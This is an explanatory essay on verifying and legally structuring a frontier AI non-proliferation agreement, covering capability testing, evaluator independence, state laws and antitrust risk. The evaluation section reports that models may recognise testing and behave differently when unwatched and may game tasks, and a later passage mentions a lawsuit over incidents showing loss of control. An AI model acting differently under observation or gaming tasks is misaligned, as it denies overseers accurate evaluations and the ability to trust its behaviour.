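Evaluators can show that a model is able to break into a bank's network by getting it to do so. If they fail, the model may still have the ability, because somebody else might succeed with more time, a better prompt, more computing power or further training. Scher writes that nobody can yet put an upper bound on a model's abilities, so a low score can't prove that a model is under an agreed limit.

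An agreement can partly address this by specifying how much effort testers must make as well as the score a model may not exceed. For example, it could require testers to retrain the model for the restricted task on a fixed computing budget. It could also set the limit well below the level the members consider dangerous. A model might still be more capable than the test showed, but the members would at least apply the same test to everyone.

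Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Evaluators can respond by reading a model's written reasoning, studying its internal workings, or looking at records of what it did in ordinary use. Each of these needs far more access than a customer has. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, though, that there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't doing it for some very long-term goal.

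Inspectors of a company's records have too much material to read. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site in all, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Better AI agents may fix this, but until then, checking an agreement that produces millions of records will require people with time to read them.

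### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator that depends on a company for money or access has an incentive to judge it leniently. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation, and the two also have a separate business relationship in which Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their products for free, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Experts with no such ties are difficult to find because the field has only a few dozen organisations.

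On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wrote that an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. The Accenture arrangement probably fails the condition about other business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators' funding to come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

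With pooled funding, each member of an agreement would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and a separate board would choose who inspects whom. A company then couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Personal ties between evaluators and companies would remain, but publishing them, as METR does, at least lets readers take them into account.

### Protecting trade secrets during an inspection

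An evaluator with full access could take what they learn to a competitor, and AI companies worry about this. The danger is greater under a non-proliferation agreement, because a careless inspector could spread the methods that the agreement is supposed to contain.

In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had an escort and used computers that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could black out sensitive passages, and CNA reports that the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. METR's rule for its Frontier Risk Report was better because it let readers know whether the missing information would have changed the conclusions. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, no company had removed additional information that was important to those conclusions.

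Scher suggests going further and letting an AI system read all of a company's code and report only whether it found a violation, so that human inspectors would never see the code. Somebody would still have to make sure that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of such automated auditors as low in 2025.

Inspectors can check most non-proliferation promises without seeing a company's most valuable secrets. To check that a company has vetted its customers, for example, they need customer files and server records, not the training code. Narrow promises are easier to inspect without exposing much.

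### What three state laws add

Outside evaluators have little leverage as long as companies can turn them away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms, and that changing this would require a law that makes them allow outside evaluation. Three American states have started to impose duties on large developers.

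California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against certain employees who disclose serious dangers. But stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If criminals stole a company's best model, the company could have no duty under that provision to report the theft until somebody was hurt, which is too late for an agreement meant to stop the model from spreading.

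New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires published frameworks, and cuts the deadline for reporting critical incidents by 12 days, to 72 hours. If weights escaped, the earlier report could give people important extra time to patch software before an attacker used the weights. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation.

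Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, unlike the other two, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This partly meets Kokotajlo's request, though an annual audit may come months after a breach.

None of these laws forbids a company to publish weights or sell to unvetted customers. But California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so firms could write a non-proliferation promise into their frameworks, which the state could then enforce. However, a company can revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

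The fines are also small. In the example above, cheating was worth a net $110 million, so even a certain $1 million fine would not deter it. A lawsuit that threatens a company's reputation or its ability to operate might do far more damage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. That case is about how OpenAI controls its models, not about who gets them. To enforce a promise about access, a state would first need evidence of who had used the model, and the company holds most of that evidence.

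## Would such an agreement break competition law?

Auditors, signed statements and penalties help firms trust one another's promises, but they are also evidence that competitors made a deal. American competition (antitrust) law forbids some deals between competitors, whatever the firms' motives. The leading AI developers could probably share warnings about hackers legally, but agreeing to hold back a finished model would be a serious legal risk unless the government had required it.

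### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a bakery that promises to buy all its flour from one mill for a year can't buy from another. The Supreme Court therefore reads Section 1 as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

A Section 1 violation requires an agreement, though an unwritten understanding can count as one. A firm that decides independently doesn't violate Section 1, even if it copies a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their least restricted models for vetted users, which is lawful under Section 1 if each made that choice alone.

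When nobody can prove an agreement directly, judges look for similar behaviour plus circumstances that make coincidence unlikely. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes a lawsuit against 12 makers of containerboard, the material in cardboard boxes. Customers alleged that the makers had raised prices together at least seven times, by about 30% in all. In September 2026 a judge let the case continue, partly because the makers had raised prices by the same $50 a ton on the same day, after two and a half years without an increase. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026) reports that another judge dismissed a case against makers of concrete additives the same week. Customers in that case had evidence of talks between executives in France, but no evidence that the companies'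 American affiliates had discussed prices or raised them in parallel.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering whether they did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes output restrictions as agreements between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of a product. A joint promise to withhold an AI model closely fits that description.

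Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or worsening products. The firms can then show that it also helps competition, but they can still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

If the agreement breaks competition law, customers and competitors can sue the firms for three times what it cost them, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges in the clearest cases. State attorneys general can also sue, and they don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

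### Can safety justify an agreement?

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry couldn't ask a court for an exemption.

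Under the decision, firms may still defend a safety rule by arguing that it makes competition work better. For example, a hospital can't easily tell which AI model is most secure. A common test would let it compare them, so developers would have to compete on security as well as price. But firms may not argue that competition itself is too dangerous. The usual reason for withholding a model is that competing to sell it would arm criminals, which is very close to the engineers' failed argument.

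An agreement may break competition law even if the firms turn away only customers they distrust. In the 1930s a guild of American dress makers refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, holding that companies could not combine to punish copying even if the copying was unlawful. AI developers that drew up a joint blacklist of customers they suspected of distillation would be in a similar position, although each may ban such customers on its own.

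Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who took no part in any sale. An agreement could also be much narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered every project, however simple. If developers restricted one biological function for nine months and published the test results behind their decision, a judge would at least have something specific to weigh. But the developers' lawyers couldn't promise that the judge would weigh it, and finding out could take years.

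### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. However, it allows an agreement that improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, if it also gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The EU exempts many joint research projects in advance because it generally expects consumers to gain from new or better products. Felstead quotes this reasoning in his longer paper.

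In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and everybody would benefit from less pollution. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. A narrow agreement to withhold a dangerous model resembles the washing-machine case, while a general agreement to improve AI models more slowly looks more like the diesel case.

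### Four kinds of cooperation

Under American law, the risk generally rises as firms move from exchanging information towards deciding together what customers can buy.

If OpenAI finds that criminals are splitting attacks into harmless-looking requests and tells Anthropic and Google how to recognise the pattern, each company still decides for itself what to do, and honest customers lose nothing. Several experts told The Indian Express that US antitrust authorities had already approved the sharing of cybersecurity information. The companies mainly have to avoid sharing prices, customer lists and launch dates. Telling competitors before publishing model weights would reveal launch dates, so a promise to give such notice would be safer if the notice went only to a public body.

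A shared test is also fairly safe if any developer can take it on equal terms and decide for itself how to respond to the result. But whoever writes the test can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market, as aicentral points out in *The "Safety" Cartel*. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with people who would vote against plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of damages to a plastics company. AI developers could do something similar by requiring a $5 million evaluation that only they can afford. The agreement becomes even riskier if a failed test automatically blocks a release.

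A joint refusal to publish weights denies customers any models the signatories would otherwise have published. If Anthropic and OpenAI signed such an agreement, a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm, because neither company publishes its best models. If Meta signed and had planned to publish, startups that would have downloaded its model for free might have to pay one of the signatories instead. The signatories would then profit from the restriction, which would make their safety argument much less convincing. They could defend the agreement more easily if it covered only a dangerous capability and left Meta free to publish a version of its model without that capability. If they also pressed cloud companies not to run non-signatories' open-weight models, they would restrict their competitors' products as well as their own.

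A joint delay is the riskiest of the four, because customers can't get the new model from any of the members, who can meanwhile keep charging for their old ones. Felstead distinguishes three versions of a pause in development, and his reasoning also applies to a delayed release. A developer that stops by itself under public pressure runs little risk. If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when they must stop, they have a better defence than if they sign with one another, though one developer's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk, and the notices, inspections and penalties needed to make it work would also prove that it exists.

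This order isn't fixed, since a test that keeps every startup out of the market for years could do more harm than a two-week delay while software makers repair a flaw. A court would consider how much of the market the members control, how long the restriction lasts, and whether customers have good alternatives. It would also consider whether the members had evidence of a specific danger and whether each could still leave the agreement.

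### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei raised the legal problem himself in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit unchecked AI progress. The limits might cover the computing power used in training, how companies structure their training runs, or how far they use AI to improve AI. He wrote that the US government didn't have to join the companies' talks but would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

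OpenAI was less worried. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Amodei and OpenAI could both be right, since competitors can legally discuss how to contain an AI agent but may need permission to agree on how fast to improve their models.

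Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He didn't name Anthropic, and he said he was giving his personal opinion. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, but his concern about who would be left out could still be right.

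The criticism continued into October. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A request that broad would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay and would make Ferguson's suspicion more reasonable.

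The law that applies to agreements on pacing also applies to agreements about who may use an existing model. Limits on access are easier to defend in some ways, because vetted customers can still choose between competing models, those models keep improving, and the limit can cover just one dangerous function. But a customer whom every developer has turned away may be able to prove exactly what it lost. A small security firm could show a judge the contracts it couldn't fulfil, whereas a subscriber who complains of a slowdown in development has to estimate how good a model would otherwise have been.

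### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI). The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in a federal court in Northern California. The four want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this gave subscribers less for their money. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

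CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the subscribers' main argument, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument follows the *Professional Engineers* decision, and it means the subscribers don't have to prove that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they even accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but not through a deal between the companies.

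The weakest part of the subscribers' case is the evidence of an agreement. Stan writes that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. But Musk's reply was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman fully endorsed the plan. Nobody announced a speed limit, a start date or a penalty. Lehane's statement is more useful to the subscribers because it suggests weeks of private contact. If the case continues, the companies may have to hand over records of that contact.

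The subscribers also say the coordination began in July, when employees of AI companies addressed *Pacing the Frontier* to the US government. Competitors are generally free to lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals. The subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They therefore have to separate what the companies asked of the government from what they promised one another, although Amodei's essay contained both.

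Finally, plaintiffs need to show that subscribers suffered a loss. Suppose a jury decided that a slowdown had made each subscription worth $1 a month less. For ten million subscribers over a year, the loss would be $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. But the jury would have to compare the actual models with those the companies would have built without the agreement, and it would award nothing if the companies had kept improving their models just as fast.

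So far the court has dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and have a private arbitrator decide the dispute instead of the court. The subscribers opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law.

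### Does Project Glasswing restrain trade?

Madhavi Singh argued in April, on the competition-policy site ProMarket, that Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview could itself violate Section 1. Members got a model that nobody else could use and exchanged technical information and best practices. If they jointly decided to exclude others, a court could treat this as a group boycott. Singh's example is Google, which could use Mythos Preview to secure its browser before its rivals secured theirs. The security company CrowdStrike had a similar advantage over smaller firms outside the programme.

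The argument is strongest if the members helped choose who got access. A supplier is generally free to choose its own customers, so Anthropic has a good defence if it made the choice alone. Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, also had early access, which weakens the browser example. Anthropic has since given access to many more organisations, which makes it harder to call the access exclusive. Even so, smaller security companies may have lost business in the first few months.

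Singh's criticism would apply more strongly to a non-proliferation agreement. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted one approved list, a company left off the list couldn't go to another of the three. They would do better to share only the criteria for vetting and let each firm make its own decision about each applicant. They could also let rejected applicants appeal to somebody outside the industry.

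### Ways to lower the legal risk

Firms can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Singh suggests that a letter could set limits on what Glasswing's members share, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use the model for. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department quickly approved several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicines. A letter makes federal action much less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't stop a private lawsuit like the subscribers'.

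General guidance would help firms that can't wait for a letter. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026. The Mercatus Center has asked the agencies to cover safety testing and common standards. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead wanted the agencies to make clear that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Another proposal would protect research partners with less than 25% of the market, which would probably do little for the leading developers. Guidelines also don't bind the courts.

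The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures firmer protection. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues successfully can recover only actual losses, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the example above. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict how members sell or license products they developed outside the venture. It would therefore protect companies' joint work on a test for hacking ability, but not a promise to withhold every model that scores too high on it.

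Firms could instead leave the test to an independent standards body that includes small developers, security researchers and the organisations that need protection. Each firm would then decide separately how to respond to the results. A 2004 law extended similar legal protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part. If those companies secretly agreed to follow the results, the body's independence wouldn't protect them legally.

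Congress could protect the promise to withhold by passing a law that exempts agreements from antitrust rules if they cover a specified danger, expire after a few months and have a public agency's approval. The law could also block state and private lawsuits over anything within those terms. The Defense Production Act already does something similar. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives firms that follow them a defence in antitrust cases. Officials used it for medical supplies during the pandemic. They might be able to use it against AI-driven attacks on infrastructure, but only if the administration wanted an agreement, and it has so far dismissed the companies' requests.

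Felstead considers a binding rule the cleanest solution. If the law required every developer to stop work on a model that crossed a set threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. A law against publishing certain weights would work the same way. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, also says regulation is the most effective way to pace AI, because it covers companies that would never cooperate voluntarily. But Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent. Until there is one, a firm that wants to withhold a model runs the least legal risk by deciding alone.
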